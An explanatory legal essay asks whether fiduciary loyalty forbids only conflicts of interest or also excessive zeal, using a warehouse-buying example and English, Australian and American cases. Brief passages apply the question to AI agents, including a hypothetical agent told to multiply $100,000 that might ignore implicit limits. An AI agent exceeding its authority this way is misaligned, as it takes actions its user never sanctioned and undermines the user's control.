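# Why duties of loyalty forbid conflicts of interest and not excessive service

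## What a duty of loyalty forbids, and what counts as excessive service

A duty of loyalty is the legal duty of people who undertake to act for someone else to serve that person in the matter at hand, and not themselves or a third party. Lawyers call anyone who owes this duty a fiduciary. Trustees, solicitors, company directors and stockbrokers are fiduciaries, and so are agents, who deal with third parties on another's behalf. The person an agent acts for is the principal. Judges also use "principal" more loosely for anyone to whom a fiduciary owes loyalty, such as the company a director runs.

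Courts enforce the duty of loyalty severely, but nearly always against agents with a conflict of interest, such as those who took a bribe, sold their own property to the principal, or worked for a competitor on the side. Agents can also fail by going too far in serving the principal. Some ignore an instruction because they think they see a better way to get what the principal wants. Others break the law for the principal's sake, or do far more damage than the job justified. Lawyers disagree about whether such excessive service is disloyal or a different kind of wrong. The question now applies to software too, because companies sell AI agents, programs that plan and take actions for a user, and these can also go too far.

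### A warehouse for at most £500,000

Suppose a furniture importer needs storage near a port. It hires a property agent to buy a warehouse there for at most £500,000 and promises her a fixed fee of £6,000 whether or not she finds one. The importer is the principal and the agent is its fiduciary.

The usual American definition of their relationship comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law on which courts lean heavily. In the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency is the fiduciary relationship that arises when one person agrees that another shall act on his behalf and under his control, and the other consents to do so. Both halves matter to the importer. If the agent signs a contract within her instructions, the importer has bought a warehouse. And the importer can ring her the next morning and tell her to look in a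 different town. DeMott (2007), in *Disloyal Agents*, points out that a principal can give new instructions even after promising in the contract not to. (Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was the Restatement's Reporter, which means its chief drafter.)

The agent's actual authority is what the importer has allowed her to do, judged by what she could reasonably believe it wanted, given what it had said and done. Her authority therefore extends past the literal words. She can surely hire a surveyor even if nobody mentioned one, but how far such implied permission goes is often hard to determine. According to DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, an agent must also read her instructions as the principal would want at the moment she acts. If the importer tells her on Monday to buy and the port announces its closure on Tuesday, Monday's order does not justify signing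 on Wednesday.

### Conflicts, profits and consent

The duty of loyalty consists mainly of two rules. The no-conflict rule forbids a fiduciary to act where a rival interest, her own or a third party's, might sway her, unless the principal gives informed consent. The no-profit rule requires her to hand over any gain she makes from her position without that consent.

Suppose the agent owns a company with a suitable warehouse, and she has the importer buy the warehouse for £480,000 without mentioning her connection to the seller. Even if an independent valuer would have set the same price, she has broken the no-conflict rule, because a seller wants a high price and a buyer's agent ought to want a low one. Nobody has to prove that she favoured herself. In *Breach of Fiduciary Duty*, a lecture given in February 2026, the Australian federal judge O'Sullivan explains that the breach lies in acting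 under a real possibility of conflict, one that a reasonable person looking at the facts would see. Far-fetched possibilities do not count. Good faith is no defence, and neither is the absence of loss. Judges mostly explain this strictness by human weakness in the face of temptation.

The no-profit rule covers some gains that involve no obvious conflict. Suppose the agent, while searching on the importer's behalf, learns that the port is about to sell a small strip of land. It is useless for storage and the importer would never want it, so she buys it and resells it at a profit. She probably still has to give up the profit, because she got the opportunity through her position. This is why *Chan v Zacharia* (1984), the Australian case on which O'Sullivan relies, treats the two rules as overlapping but distinct.

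Conflicts that arise from acting for a third party can be worse than conflicts of self-interest, because the agent may have no honest way to resolve the conflict. DeMott's example is *Hilton v. Barker Booth & Eastwood*, which the House of Lords decided in 2005. A firm of solicitors acted for both sides in a land sale. The buyer had recently come out of prison after a conviction for fraud, and the firm had lent him his whole deposit. It told the seller neither fact. Disclosing the conviction would have breached the firm's loyalty to the buyer, but keeping quiet breached its duty to the seller.

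The principal's informed consent cures a conflict, but under section 8.06 of the Restatement the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every material fact that she knows or should know would affect the principal's judgement. The consent must also concern a particular transaction, or a type of transaction that both sides could expect in the ordinary course of the work. A line in the engagement letter that lets the agent "act despite any conflict" would therefore not protect her. She would probably be protected if she emailed the importer to say that she owns the building, what she paid for it and what the valuer thinks it is worth, and the importer then agreed.

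The legal duty of loyalty is much narrower than loyalty in everyday speech. In *Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (a 2006 article with the same title as the Australian lecture), DeMott contrasts it with the philosopher Josiah Royce's 1908 definition of loyalty as a person's "thoroughgoing devotion" to a cause. She argues that the law forbids self-dealing and other self-serving conduct within the scope of the relationship unless the beneficiary has consented, but does not require devotion. This difference matters for excessive service because an agent devoted in Royce's sense might be especially likely to go too far.

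### The rest of what an agent owes

Loyalty is one part of a longer list. The Restatement separates duties of loyalty from what it calls duties of performance, which older accounts called duties of "service and obedience". These are the main ones, with a breach of each by the property agent:

| Section | Duty | A breach in the warehouse example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.01 | Act loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the agency | The general principle behind the next four |
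| 8.02 | Take no material benefit from a third party through the position | She accepts £20,000 from the seller |
| 8.03 | Do not deal with the principal as, or for, an adverse party | She sells the importer her own building |
| 8.04 | Do not compete with the principal or help its competitors | She steers a rival importer to the best site |
| 8.05 | Do not use the principal's property or secrets for oneself or a third party | She tells the seller, as a favour, that the importer will go to £500,000 |
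| 8.08 | Use the care, competence and diligence normal for such agents | She skips the survey and misses a failing roof |
| 8.09 | Stay within actual authority and obey lawful instructions | She pays £530,000 |
| 8.10 | Act reasonably and avoid conduct likely to damage the principal's enterprise | She threatens the seller in the importer's name, and the other port traders hear of it |

An agent must also keep to her contract, pass on relevant information and keep proper accounts. In every breach of sections 8.02 to 8.05, someone other than the principal stands to gain. A breach of sections 8.08 to 8.10 need not benefit anyone else, so an agent can commit one purely out of enthusiasm for her principal.

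An agent who exceeds her authority must make good the principal's loss, but a disloyal agent must give up her gain even if the principal lost nothing, and may forfeit her pay as well. In *Phansalkar v. Andersen Weinroth* (2003), an investment banker secretly accepted personal investment opportunities from clients on three of his four deals. A federal appeals court held that he could lose all his pay for the year and a half of disloyalty, including what he had earned while working honestly on the fourth deal. Later courts have tended to treat forfeiture as discretionary, but it remains a severe remedy. The rules on consent also differ. DeMott notes in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that a contract can raise or lower the standard of care in general terms, but a principal can excuse disloyalty only by the specific, informed consent described in section 8.06.

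In *Merrill Lynch v. Cheng* (1990), a stockbroker ignored his customer's instructions and bought too many stock options, which then fell in value. DeMott classes the overbuying as a breach of a duty of performance only, which is the milder category. The broker then offered the customer a choice between selling the options and sending more money, without mentioning that the customer could reject the purchases altogether. That omission increased the loss for which the customer could claim.

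### Three ways of going too far

Excessive means are acts that an agent intends to serve the principal but that are unauthorised, unlawful or out of proportion to the task.

An unauthorised act can be a good bargain. The agent finds a building worth £600,000 that the seller will let go for £530,000 if she signs today, and she signs while the importer is on a plane. If the seller had reason to think that she had authority, the contract may well bind the importer, because private limits on an agent's authority do not bind outsiders who reasonably rely on appearances. The importer can afterwards ratify the purchase, that is, approve it with knowledge of the material facts, and then she has committed no breach. If the importer regularly accepts unauthorised acts without complaint, she may reasonably conclude that she has wider authority in future. But she cannot enlarge her authority by herself,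 because, as DeMott says of agents generally, a power to do so would be incompatible with the principal's control.

Unlawful acts are usually unauthorised as well, since few agents could reasonably believe that their principal wants a crime committed. But if the importer ordered the agent to forge a fire certificate, the agent would have permission, and the objection to the forgery would have to rest on something else. The Restatement's duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions, so she would breach no duty by refusing.

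Disproportion is the vaguest of the three. Suppose the importer tells the agent to spend whatever she needs on enquiries, and she pays private investigators £45,000 to follow the seller lawfully for three months, hoping to lower the price by £10,000. No instruction or statute forbids this, but it is absurd, and a court would probably apply the duty of care. Cases in which the service harms outsiders are harder, because the principal may be happy with the result.

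Open-ended goals make this harder, which is one reason lawyers have begun to write about AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) describes a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. He asks whether the agent may use any platform that turns a profit or whether implicit limits apply. The comparison with human agents is only an analogy. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook chapter on agency that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as a go-between.

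### Two faults, four cases

A rival interest and excessive means are separate things, and an agent can have either one without the other. For the warehouse that gives four cases:

| | Means within bounds | Means excessive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No rival interest** | She buys a stranger's warehouse for £480,000 after a proper survey | She pays a port official £5,000 of her own money so that the importer's bid wins |
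| **Rival interest** | She buys from her own company at a fair £480,000 and does not tell the importer | She takes £20,000 from the seller and pays £560,000 |

The honest purchase raises no problem. The purchase from her own company is a plain breach of loyalty, although the importer has a sound building at the market price. With the kickback she commits two wrongs at once, since she has sold her judgement to the seller and gone £60,000 over her limit. A real case not far from it is *Tarnowski v. Resop*, from Minnesota in 1952. An agent who was supposed to investigate a business took a secret commission from the sellers, inspected it only superficially, misstated material facts and advised his principal to buy. The principal recovered both the commission and his losses. (Resop did too little work, not too much, so the fit is imperfect.)

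Whether the bribe was disloyal is disputed. The agent paid it with her own money, her fee is fixed, and only the importer benefits. But she has committed a crime and exposed her client to scandal.

On the narrow reading, the duty of loyalty concerns only whether a fiduciary had a rival interest, so she does not breach it by serving her principal excessively. The limits of her authority, the duty of care and the criminal law determine how far she may go. Australian law supports this reading most strongly. In *Breen v Williams* (1996), two judges of the High Court described fiduciary duties as prohibitions on unauthorised benefits and on conflicts, and said that the law otherwise imposes no positive duty on a fiduciary to act in the other person's interests. *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) makes a similar division between a general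 duty of loyalty, which forbids conflicts, and a general duty of care, which sets an objective standard of conduct.

One reply is that loyalty has limits of its own, and American law offers some support for this. Section 8.01 imposes a positive duty to act loyally "for the principal's benefit", and DeMott describes the duty to obey lawful instructions as "inseparably linked" to it, even though she classes obedience as a duty of performance. She also gives an example of disloyalty that involves no rival interest, in which an agent stops work without telling the principal. If loyalty can forbid that, it might forbid the bribe too. Delaware's courts already regard directors who make their company break the law as disloyal, a view that Open Casebook illustrates with *Guttman v. Huang* (2003). However, the article *Pernicious Loyalty* warns that limiting loyalty alters the relationship between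 fiduciary and beneficiary, and perhaps makes it less valuable.

The other reply is that, even if the narrow reading is right, the bribe may not belong where the table puts it, because an agent's zeal often hides a rival interest. In an illustration from the Restatement, the owner of a racehorse called Grace hires a jockey for $500. A gambler who has bet heavily on Grace secretly promises the jockey $5,000 if she wins, and she does. Owner and jockey both wanted the win, yet the jockey has breached his duty of loyalty. DeMott explains that the owner may not have wanted the horse to strain so hard that she would run badly in her next races, and that the side payment could bias how the jockey understood his instructions. In this case, the risk of excessive service comes from the rival interest.

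The property agent could come under the same suspicion if the importer replaced her fixed fee with a secret bonus from someone who wanted the sale to go through. Even the broker in *Cheng* could, since stockbrokers have commonly earned more by trading more. But every paid agent hopes to please the client and get more work, and if that hope counted as a rival interest, they would all break the no-conflict rule.

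## Boardman and Mothew: an honest profit and a careless mistake

If loyalty concerns only rival interests, an agent can be disloyal even when she makes her principal richer, and she can lose her principal's money through bad work without being disloyal. English courts have reached both results in cases about solicitors.

### The solicitor who made money for a trust

Charles Phipps left a trust for his family that held 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in Lester & Harris, a struggling private textile company. The trust's solicitor, Tom Boardman, estimated that the company's assets came to about £10 a share. In December 1956 he went to the annual meeting on the trust's behalf with Tom Phipps, one of Charles's sons. The directors struck them as hostile, and Boardman concluded that somebody friendly had to buy control of the company.

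The trust's terms did not allow it to buy the shares, it had no money to do so, and a court would probably have refused permission. One of the trustees, an accountant called Fox, also opposed the purchase. He testified that he would not have considered buying "under any circumstances", as quoted by the House of Lords in *Phipps v Boardman* (1966) (usually called *Boardman v Phipps*). So Boardman and Tom Phipps decided to buy the shares themselves, with their own money and at their own risk. Fox said he was "only too glad", because he disliked holding a minority stake under unfriendly directors.

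Boardman and Phipps bought about 2,900 shares at £3 each and more than 15,000 at £4 10s, according to Hicks in *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps*, and ended up with almost all the shares that the trust did not own. Boardman became chairman and sold the Australian business and the Coventry factory. The company paid out £5 17s 6d a share from the proceeds, which gave the trust £47,000 on its 8,000 shares, and the shares were worth no less than before. Boardman and Phipps made £75,000.

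Boardman then offered to buy out Tom's brother John, who asked questions and eventually sued. John was entitled to five-eighteenths of the estate and claimed the same fraction of the profit, nearly £21,000 before deductions. He did not allege dishonesty. He won in all three courts, though only by three votes to two in the House of Lords.

The majority, Lords Cohen, Hodson and Guest, held the two men liable because they had used information and an opportunity they got while acting for the trust. Boardman had negotiated with the company's chairman for eighteen months as the trust's representative, and in that role obtained detailed trading accounts and learned about the factories. An ordinary bidder would probably have seen much less. Only the trustees' informed consent would have been a defence, and the fact that Fox was glad did not amount to informed consent.

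The three judges in the majority disagreed about whether the information was the trust's property. Hodson and Guest thought it was. Cohen doubted that information is property in the strict sense, but thought it enough that Boardman had obtained it through his position. The majority also saw a possible conflict of interest. The trustees might have asked Boardman, their solicitor, whether to seek a court's permission to buy the shares, and by then he had a reason to advise against it. John Phipps had not relied on this point at the trial. Lord Denning raised it in the Court of Appeal, "almost as an afterthought" in Hicks's words.

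Lord Upjohn and Viscount Dilhorne dissented. Upjohn accepted that the rule is strict, but said it applies only where a reasonable person looking at the facts would see a "real sensible possibility of conflict". He saw none here, because the trustees were never going to buy. If they had asked Boardman for advice, he could have told them to ask someone else. The majority disagreed with Upjohn on the facts, but his test is still used, and it is essentially the one O'Sullivan gives in his lecture.

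Boardman's honesty did help him when the judges decided how much he had to pay. The trial judge, Wilberforce, let the two men deduct their expenses and a "liberal" allowance for their work and skill, and the higher courts agreed. Denning explained that they had acted openly but mistakenly, and that an agent who had dealt dishonestly or in secret might get no allowance.

One exchange at the trial comes close to a case of excessive service. Counsel asked Fox how he would have reacted if the two men had bought all the shares as agents for the trustees and then told him to complete the contract. Fox replied, "They were not doing it for the trustees; that was the whole point." If they had been, Boardman would have had no profit and no rival interest. He would have committed the trust to a purchase it had neither the power nor the money to make, and his fault would have been acting without authority.

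### The solicitor who forgot a second mortgage

In August 1988 a solicitor called Mothew acted for a couple who were buying a house in Romford for £73,000. As was usual, he also acted for their lender, a building society. It was to lend £59,000 on condition that the buyers found the other £14,000 themselves and arranged no second mortgage. But they still owed their bank £3,350 from their previous house, and the bank wanted a second mortgage on the new one to secure that debt. Mothew knew this because he had given the bank an undertaking about the title deeds. He then told the society in a signed report that there was no further borrowing. Everyone treated this as an oversight.

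The buyers soon stopped paying. The society sold the house in February 1991 for a little under £53,000 and sued Mothew for its loss of just over £6,000. He admitted negligence and breach of contract, but in the lower courts both sides accepted that the society could recover damages for these only if it would have refused the loan had it known about the second mortgage. Mothew said that in the boom of 1988 the society would have lent anyway, and it had consented to the registration of the bank's mortgage a few months later. The society therefore argued that he had also committed a breach of trust or fiduciary duty, and that for this it did not need to prove what it would have done. Two judges accepted some version of this argument and gave the society judgment for the £59,000 less what it had recovered.

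The Court of Appeal in *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996) reversed them. Lord Justice Millett, who gave the leading judgment, remarked that lenders were turning to equity because the ordinary rules on damages might not cover all their losses after the property crash. Equity is the body of law, originally from the Court of Chancery, that contains the rules on trusts and fiduciaries. Millett confined the term "fiduciary duty" to duties that only fiduciaries owe. A solicitor owes his client care and skill, but so do surveyors and surgeons, so carelessness alone does not breach a fiduciary duty. Millett distinguished it from disloyalty, saying that a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best for his master" is not unfaithful.

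Mothew did have a third party to favour, because he also acted for the buyers, but the society knew this and had agreed to it. Millett said that a solicitor in this position breaches his duty of loyalty if he intentionally prefers one client to the other, even without dishonesty, but not if an oversight happens to help one of them. He also rejected the claim for breach of trust. Mothew held the £59,000 on trust until completion, but the society had authorised him to pay it out for the purchase. Although the society had relied on an untrue report, it had not withdrawn that authority when he paid. That left the claim in negligence, which Millett made somewhat easier to prove. The society had to show that it had relied on the report and what loss the mistake had caused, but not that the truth would have stopped the loan.

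The two cases fit the narrow reading well. Boardman had to pay even though his principal was £47,000 better off, while Mothew, whose principal was £6,000 worse off, had to pay only if the principal could prove that his mistake caused the loss.

### Why honesty is no defence

In an earlier case, *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver* (1942), a cinema company wanted to lease two more cinemas through a subsidiary. The landlord insisted that the subsidiary have £5,000 in capital, but the company could provide only £2,000. The directors bought shares in the subsidiary to make up the difference and later sold them at a profit. The House of Lords made them hand the profit over to the company, although the deal would have collapsed without their money. Lord Russell said that the liability did not depend on bad faith, or on whether the company had lost or gained.

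Judges and scholars have given several reasons for this severity. If any of them applied equally to zeal, it would also be a reason to treat zeal as disloyal.

The oldest reason is that an agent can easily hide a betrayal. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of Romford market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, found no fraud, but he made the trustee give up the lease and the profits. He admitted it might seem hard that the trustee alone "of all mankind" could not have the lease. As Lord Leggatt explained in the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), a trustee who could take the lease after a refusal might be tempted to engineer the refusal, or not to try very hard to renew it. The child would never know. In *Ex parte James* (1803), a solicitor had bought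 property from a bankrupt's estate for which he was acting. Lord Eldon said that courts must set aside honest purchases along with dishonest ones, because in most such cases no court can find out the truth.

This does not carry over well to excessive service. If the property agent overspends, the price is in the contract, and nobody has to examine her motives to see that it is above her limit. Some excess is secret, and an agent who bribed the port official would probably not tell the importer. But once the bribe is discovered, a court does not need to know why she paid it, since her devotion to the importer is no defence to the crime. *Keech* goes further and forbids a whole type of transaction to catch wrongs that nobody can detect. It is hard to think of a similar ban for zeal, because an agent can't avoid wanting to do her job in the way that a trustee can avoid taking a lease.

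The Supreme Court has also cast some doubt on this reason. In *Rukhadze* the defendants argued that courts had refused to ask what would have happened without the breach only because such questions used to be too hard to answer. Lord Briggs replied that the refusal had "nothing at all to do with forensic difficulty". He was discussing hypothetical profits, not hidden motives, so Eldon's point may stand. But Briggs based the two rules on human weakness in the face of temptation, and that reason applies to zeal even less. The rules counter temptation by removing the reward, and an overzealous agent on a fixed fee has made no gain for a court to order her to hand over.

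Matthew Conaglen's book *Fiduciary Loyalty* (2010) offers a different explanation, that the conflict rules protect an agent's other duties. As Valsan (2016) summarises it in *Fiduciary Duties, Conflict of Interest and Proper Exercise of Judgment*, the rules make proper performance of those duties more likely by keeping away influences that would interfere with it. The property agent must take care to find a sound building at a good price. She is more likely to neglect that duty if she owns the building, so the law forbids her to sell it to her client.

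If Conaglen is right, the narrow reading follows fairly directly. An agent who overspends breaks one of the duties that the conflict rules exist to protect, without breaking the conflict rules themselves. Similarly, a warehouse may ban smoking to prevent fires, but an electrical fire doesn't violate the ban.

The law has reason to treat conflicts differently from enthusiasm, even though both can make agents overstep and Conaglen's logic might therefore seem to cover both. A rule against conflicts gives the agent something definite to do. She can disclose her interest and ask for consent, or step aside and let another agent handle the matter. A rule against enthusiasm would have to specify how much was too much, and a principal usually wants a good deal of it. He often pays for it with a success fee. If the fee pushes the agent too far, he at least knew about the fee when he hired her.

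Valsan, a company lawyer at Edinburgh, disagrees with Conaglen, whose theory he regards as a variant of the traditional view that a conflict sets the agent's interests against the principal's. He also thinks that deterring others is a poor reason to take money from someone honest. He begins with Admiral John Byng, whom the Royal Navy shot in 1757 for "not doing his utmost" to save Minorca from the French. Voltaire joked that the English liked to kill an admiral now and then to encourage the others, and English judges have since quoted him seriously to explain why fiduciary law is so harsh.

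On his account the conflict is between an interest and a task. A fiduciary has to exercise judgement for someone else, and an interest in the result tends to distort that judgement. He draws on psychology and behavioural economics to argue that this happens unpredictably, even to people who honestly try to put the interest aside. The agent who owns the warehouse may sincerely believe that the roof will last another twenty years. Nobody, including the agent, can measure how far her ownership influenced her, so the sensible course is to remove the interest. This seems the best explanation of *Boardman*. If the trustees had asked Boardman about buying the shares, he might have given them his honest opinion, but he was no longer a reliable judge after putting his own money into the scheme.

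Of these reasons, Valsan's extends furthest to excessive service. A property agent who has spent six weeks pursuing one warehouse may have stopped noticing its faults, and may easily believe that the importer would not mind spending another £30,000. Zeal can distort judgement much as money does. It does not fit Valsan's definition of a conflict, though, because that requires an interest, either the agent's or someone else's, and attachment to finishing a job is not obviously an interest. But Valsan also says the conflict rules protect a core duty to decide on the relevant considerations and leave out the irrelevant ones. An agent who gives no thought to her spending limit, or to the risk of prosecution, has plainly left out something relevant. Whether that makes her disloyal depends on whether the core duty is part of loyalty.

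### From a careless agent to an overzealous one

*Mothew* does not by itself establish the narrow reading. The incompetent servant is not disloyal, because he means well, and the overzealous servant also means well. But Mothew did not know that he was departing from his instructions, whereas the agent who signs at £530,000 while her client is on a plane knows that she is departing from hers. Someone could therefore accept everything Millett said about incompetence and still think that deliberately overriding a principal is a kind of infidelity.

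Millett's remark about intention fits the narrow reading better. He said that a breach of loyalty by a solicitor with two clients must be intentional, but the intention required is to prefer one client over the other. The property agent acts on purpose, which might seem to help such a critic, but she does not prefer anyone to the importer. Still, Millett was not thinking about zeal, and *Mothew* does not settle the matter.

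A nearer comparison is the UK Supreme Court's *AIB Group v Mark Redler & Co* (2014), in which solicitors went beyond what their client had authorised. In 2006 AIB agreed to lend a couple, the Sondhis, £3.3 million against their home, valued at £4.25 million. Barclays already had a mortgage on the home, securing about £1.5 million on two accounts. AIB told its solicitors to pay Barclays off, so that its own mortgage would rank first, and to hold the money on trust until completion. The solicitors rang Barclays to ask how much was owed, were given the balance on only one account and took it for the total. They paid Barclays about £1.2 million and sent the other £2.1 million, less expenses, to the Sondhis. Barclays was still owed some £309,000 and refused to release its mortgage.

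The Sondhis defaulted, Barclays sold the house for £1.2 million in 2011, and the bank received £867,697. The bank demanded roughly £2.5 million from the solicitors, which was the whole loan less that sum. The solicitors offered to pay about £275,000, the loss their mistake had caused.

The bank accepted that the solicitors had acted in good faith, but they were still liable for breach of trust. The trial judge thought that the breach covered only the £300,000 or so that had gone to the wrong people. The Court of Appeal held that the solicitors had no authority to release any of the money until Barclays had given them a proper redemption statement and an undertaking. Both courts nevertheless awarded only £273,777 plus interest, and the Supreme Court agreed. If the solicitors had acted properly, the loan would have gone ahead and the bank would have had a first mortgage, so it could recover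 only the difference that the first mortgage would have made.

English law thus deals with the honest agent who exceeds his authority outside the law on conflicts. The courts decided *AIB* on breach of trust, although the bank had also pleaded breach of fiduciary duty. They asked what would have happened if the solicitors had followed their instructions, a question courts refuse to ask about a secret profit. In *Rukhadze* Lord Briggs called compensation for loss and an account of profits "like chalk and cheese".

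*AIB* has two weaknesses as a precedent for zeal. First, the solicitors were strictly liable partly because they held the bank's money on trust, and many agents hold no money for their principals. The property agent who only signs a contract would be liable for exceeding her authority, but not as a trustee. Second, the solicitors, like Mothew, had made a mistake. A better test would be a firm that knew its figures were incomplete and paid anyway because its client was in a hurry. The bank in *AIB* might even have been pleased at the time, since the trial judge found that it was very keen to do business with the Sondhis.

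A deliberate overpayment of that kind would still be a breach of trust, since the limits of the firm's authority would be the same whatever it knew. But its knowledge could matter under section 61 of the Trustee Act 1925, which allows a court to excuse a trustee who acted honestly and reasonably and ought fairly to be excused. The solicitors in *AIB* asked for this relief, but neither the trial judge nor the Court of Appeal needed to decide whether they deserved it. A firm that paid knowing it had no permission would find it much harder to call its conduct reasonable. Its knowledge would make its fault worse but would not give it a conflict of interest.

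The solicitors' behaviour after the payment is more worrying. They did not tell the bank about their error at once, because they hoped to put it right. Perhaps they were thinking only of their client, but a firm that has made an expensive mistake also has an interest in keeping quiet about it. An overzealous agent can easily end up in the same position. She may have no rival interest when she signs the contract to buy at £530,000, but if the importer is angry and she hides the contract to protect herself, she then has one.

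### Thin and thick loyalty

On the "thin" view, loyalty consists only of the no-conflict and no-profit rules. This view is dominant in Australia, where *Breen v Williams* is the usual authority. It implies the narrow reading and has the practical advantage of confining the most severe remedies to cases where someone may have been bought. Oddly, it also implies that a trustee who does nothing for thirty years may be perfectly loyal, though he will have broken other duties.

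"Thick" views add some positive requirement. English law is somewhat thicker than Australian law, because Millett's list of fiduciary duties in *Mothew* begins with a duty to act in good faith, before the rules on profits and conflicts. But thick views differ in what they add, and under some of them zeal would not be a breach of loyalty.

Some writers say that loyalty requires the fiduciary to act for the sake of the principal. An overzealous agent meets this requirement better than most people do. The main duty of British company directors, under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, is similarly to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success. A director who sincerely believes that a reckless scheme will save the company has not obviously broken this duty, even if a court finds him careless.

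Other writers focus on how a fiduciary decides. Lionel Smith, whose 2014 article on fiduciary relationships Valsan cites, argues that someone who takes on decisions for another must exercise judgement loyally. If loyal judgement includes attention to everything relevant, an agent can fail to exercise it by fixating on one goal. The property agent who hires investigators for £45,000 in the hope of saving £10,000 has probably not weighed the cost at all. But if she did weigh it, and decided that a lower price was worth it because it would impress the importer's shareholders, the complaint is only that she weighed it badly, and *Mothew* treats bad judgement as a matter for the duty of care. This version of thick loyalty therefore covers an overzealous agent much more easily when she ignored the cost than when she considered it.

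A duty of loyalty would forbid deliberate excessive service only if it included limits that the agent may not cross for any reason. One possible limit is the proper purpose rule, which the directors in *Hogg v Cramphorn* broke by creating votes to protect their company. Another is a ban on breaking the law for a company's profit, as in the American *Massey Energy* litigation. Someone with a thin view of loyalty can accept both limits but say that they come from other rules. The disagreement matters mostly for remedies, such as the loss of pay described in *Phansalkar*, and for what a principal can excuse in advance.

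Valsan wants to widen the duty of loyalty only within limits. He criticises lists that include care, confidentiality and disclosure among fiduciary duties, because many non-fiduciaries owe those duties too. The same objection applies to much of the law on excessive means. A builder who exceeds his instructions and a tourist who bribes an official are both liable, though neither owes anyone loyalty.

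### The Supreme Court in 2025

The appeal in *Rukhadze*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2025, directly challenged *Boardman*. A Georgian billionaire, Badri Patarkatsishvili, died in 2008 and left assets hidden around the world. A company that employed Irakli Rukhadze began helping the family to recover them. After disparaging the company's owner to the family, Rukhadze and two colleagues left in 2011 and took over the work. They made a net profit of $179 million. The trial judge let them keep a quarter for their skill and effort and ordered them to pay the rest, about $134 million plus interest.

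They argued that they should pay only for profits they could not have made honestly, and that they could have earned the same money without any breach had they resigned a little earlier. All seven justices dismissed the appeal. Lord Briggs, with whom three others agreed, said that such a defence would turn a simple duty to avoid conflicts into a duty to avoid profits that the fiduciary could not have made in another way. He added that in many cases, as in *Boardman*, the principal gets a benefit that the fiduciary could never have obtained for him, and that a strict rule generally requires accepting this. According to the court's press summary, Lord Leggatt, Lord Burrows and Lady Rose reached the same result by different reasoning.

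Briggs repeatedly described what a fiduciary owes as "single-minded loyalty", a phrase of Millett's that could easily suggest a duty of devotion. A few months later the UK Supreme Court in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025) explained what it meant. Three customers had bought cars on credit, and in each case the lender had paid the dealer a commission that the customer knew little or nothing about. The customers said that the dealers were fiduciaries and that the commissions were secret profits or bribes. Five justices unanimously disagreed. A car dealer is selling a car, and nobody could reasonably suppose that he has put his own interests aside. (One customer, Marcus Johnson, still won under a consumer credit statute, largely because his commission was so big.)

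To decide this, the court had to say what a fiduciary undertakes, and it held that he takes responsibility for acting exclusively on someone else's behalf. He can do this by expressly undertaking to exclude his own interests and those of third parties. "That is what loyalty means and requires in this context", the justices wrote. They also warned against misunderstanding the word "single-minded". A trustee of a family fund who has to give money to one child and refuse another is loyal to both if he chooses impartially and has no interest of his own in the choice. Elsewhere the justices spoke of an "attitude of altruism", which an overzealous agent has to a high degree.

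*Hopcraft* is the strongest recent English support for the narrow reading, but the court did not rule on excessive service. The issue was whether the dealers were fiduciaries, so the court had no reason to consider how far a loyal fiduciary may go in serving a principal. It also quoted Millett's whole list, including the duty of good faith, and called it a classic description.

In *Rukhadze*, moreover, Lord Leggatt described the fiduciary's duty in words that, taken literally, do not always require a conflict of interest. He thought the name "profit rule" misleading, since there is nothing wrong with making a profit as such. He said the duty is not to use the principal's property, or information and opportunities that count as property, for one's own benefit "or indeed for any purpose outside the scope of the fiduciary's authority". Under the quoted words, Boardman would have breached the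 duty if he had spent the trust's own money on shares that it had no power to buy, even if he had not hoped to gain anything himself. None of the other justices adopted this wording, and the case did not depend on it, because the men involved had taken $179 million for themselves.

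## Hogg v Cramphorn: directors who created votes to protect their company

Under the proper purpose rule, a person who holds a power on behalf of others may use it only for the purposes for which he received it, however good his motive. Directors can break this rule while staying within the literal terms of the power and making nothing for themselves, so such a breach comes closer to excessive service than anything in *Boardman* or *Mothew*. The best-known English example is the Chancery Division's *Hogg v Cramphorn Ltd* (1966), in which a board created extra votes and gave them to its allies to stop a takeover, honestly believing that this was best for the company. The case is the closest legal precedent for an agent that gains influence on its principal's behalf.

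### Ten votes a share

Cramphorn Ltd sold corn and seed through 60 shops in East Anglia and the south-east of England. Its chairman and managing director was Colonel Cramphorn, whose father and great-uncle had run the original businesses. In March 1963 a Mr Baxter, who had no experience of the trade, offered to buy all the shares for about £203,000, at 25 shillings for each preference share and 50 shillings for each ordinary share. The company's properties alone were valued in its books at £207,000 and were worth considerably more, so the directors had some grounds for disliking the offer.

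But the directors, their relations and their friends held only about 37,000 of the 126,181 shares, and every share had one vote. On 18 April the company set up a trust to hold shares for its employees. The three trustees were the Colonel, a partner in the company's auditing firm, and an employee. The directors issued them 5,707 new preference shares at £1 each, attached ten votes to each share, and lent the trustees the full price, interest-free, from the company's money. On the same day Baxter learned that the board would not put his offer to the shareholders.

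The new shares were about 4 per cent of the total, but the extra votes gave the directors' side a majority:

| | Votes on the directors' side | All votes | Proportion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the issue | about 37,000 | 126,181 | 29% |
| With ten votes for each new share | about 94,000 | 183,251 | 51% |
| With one vote for each new share | about 42,700 | 131,888 | 32% |

In May the board decided to lend the trustees another £28,293, enough to buy about 22,600 existing preference shares at 25 shillings each, the price Baxter had offered. If all those shares came from outsiders, the directors' side would have had just under half the votes even without the special voting rights. Samuel Hogg, who had recently become the registered holder of 50 ordinary shares, sued.

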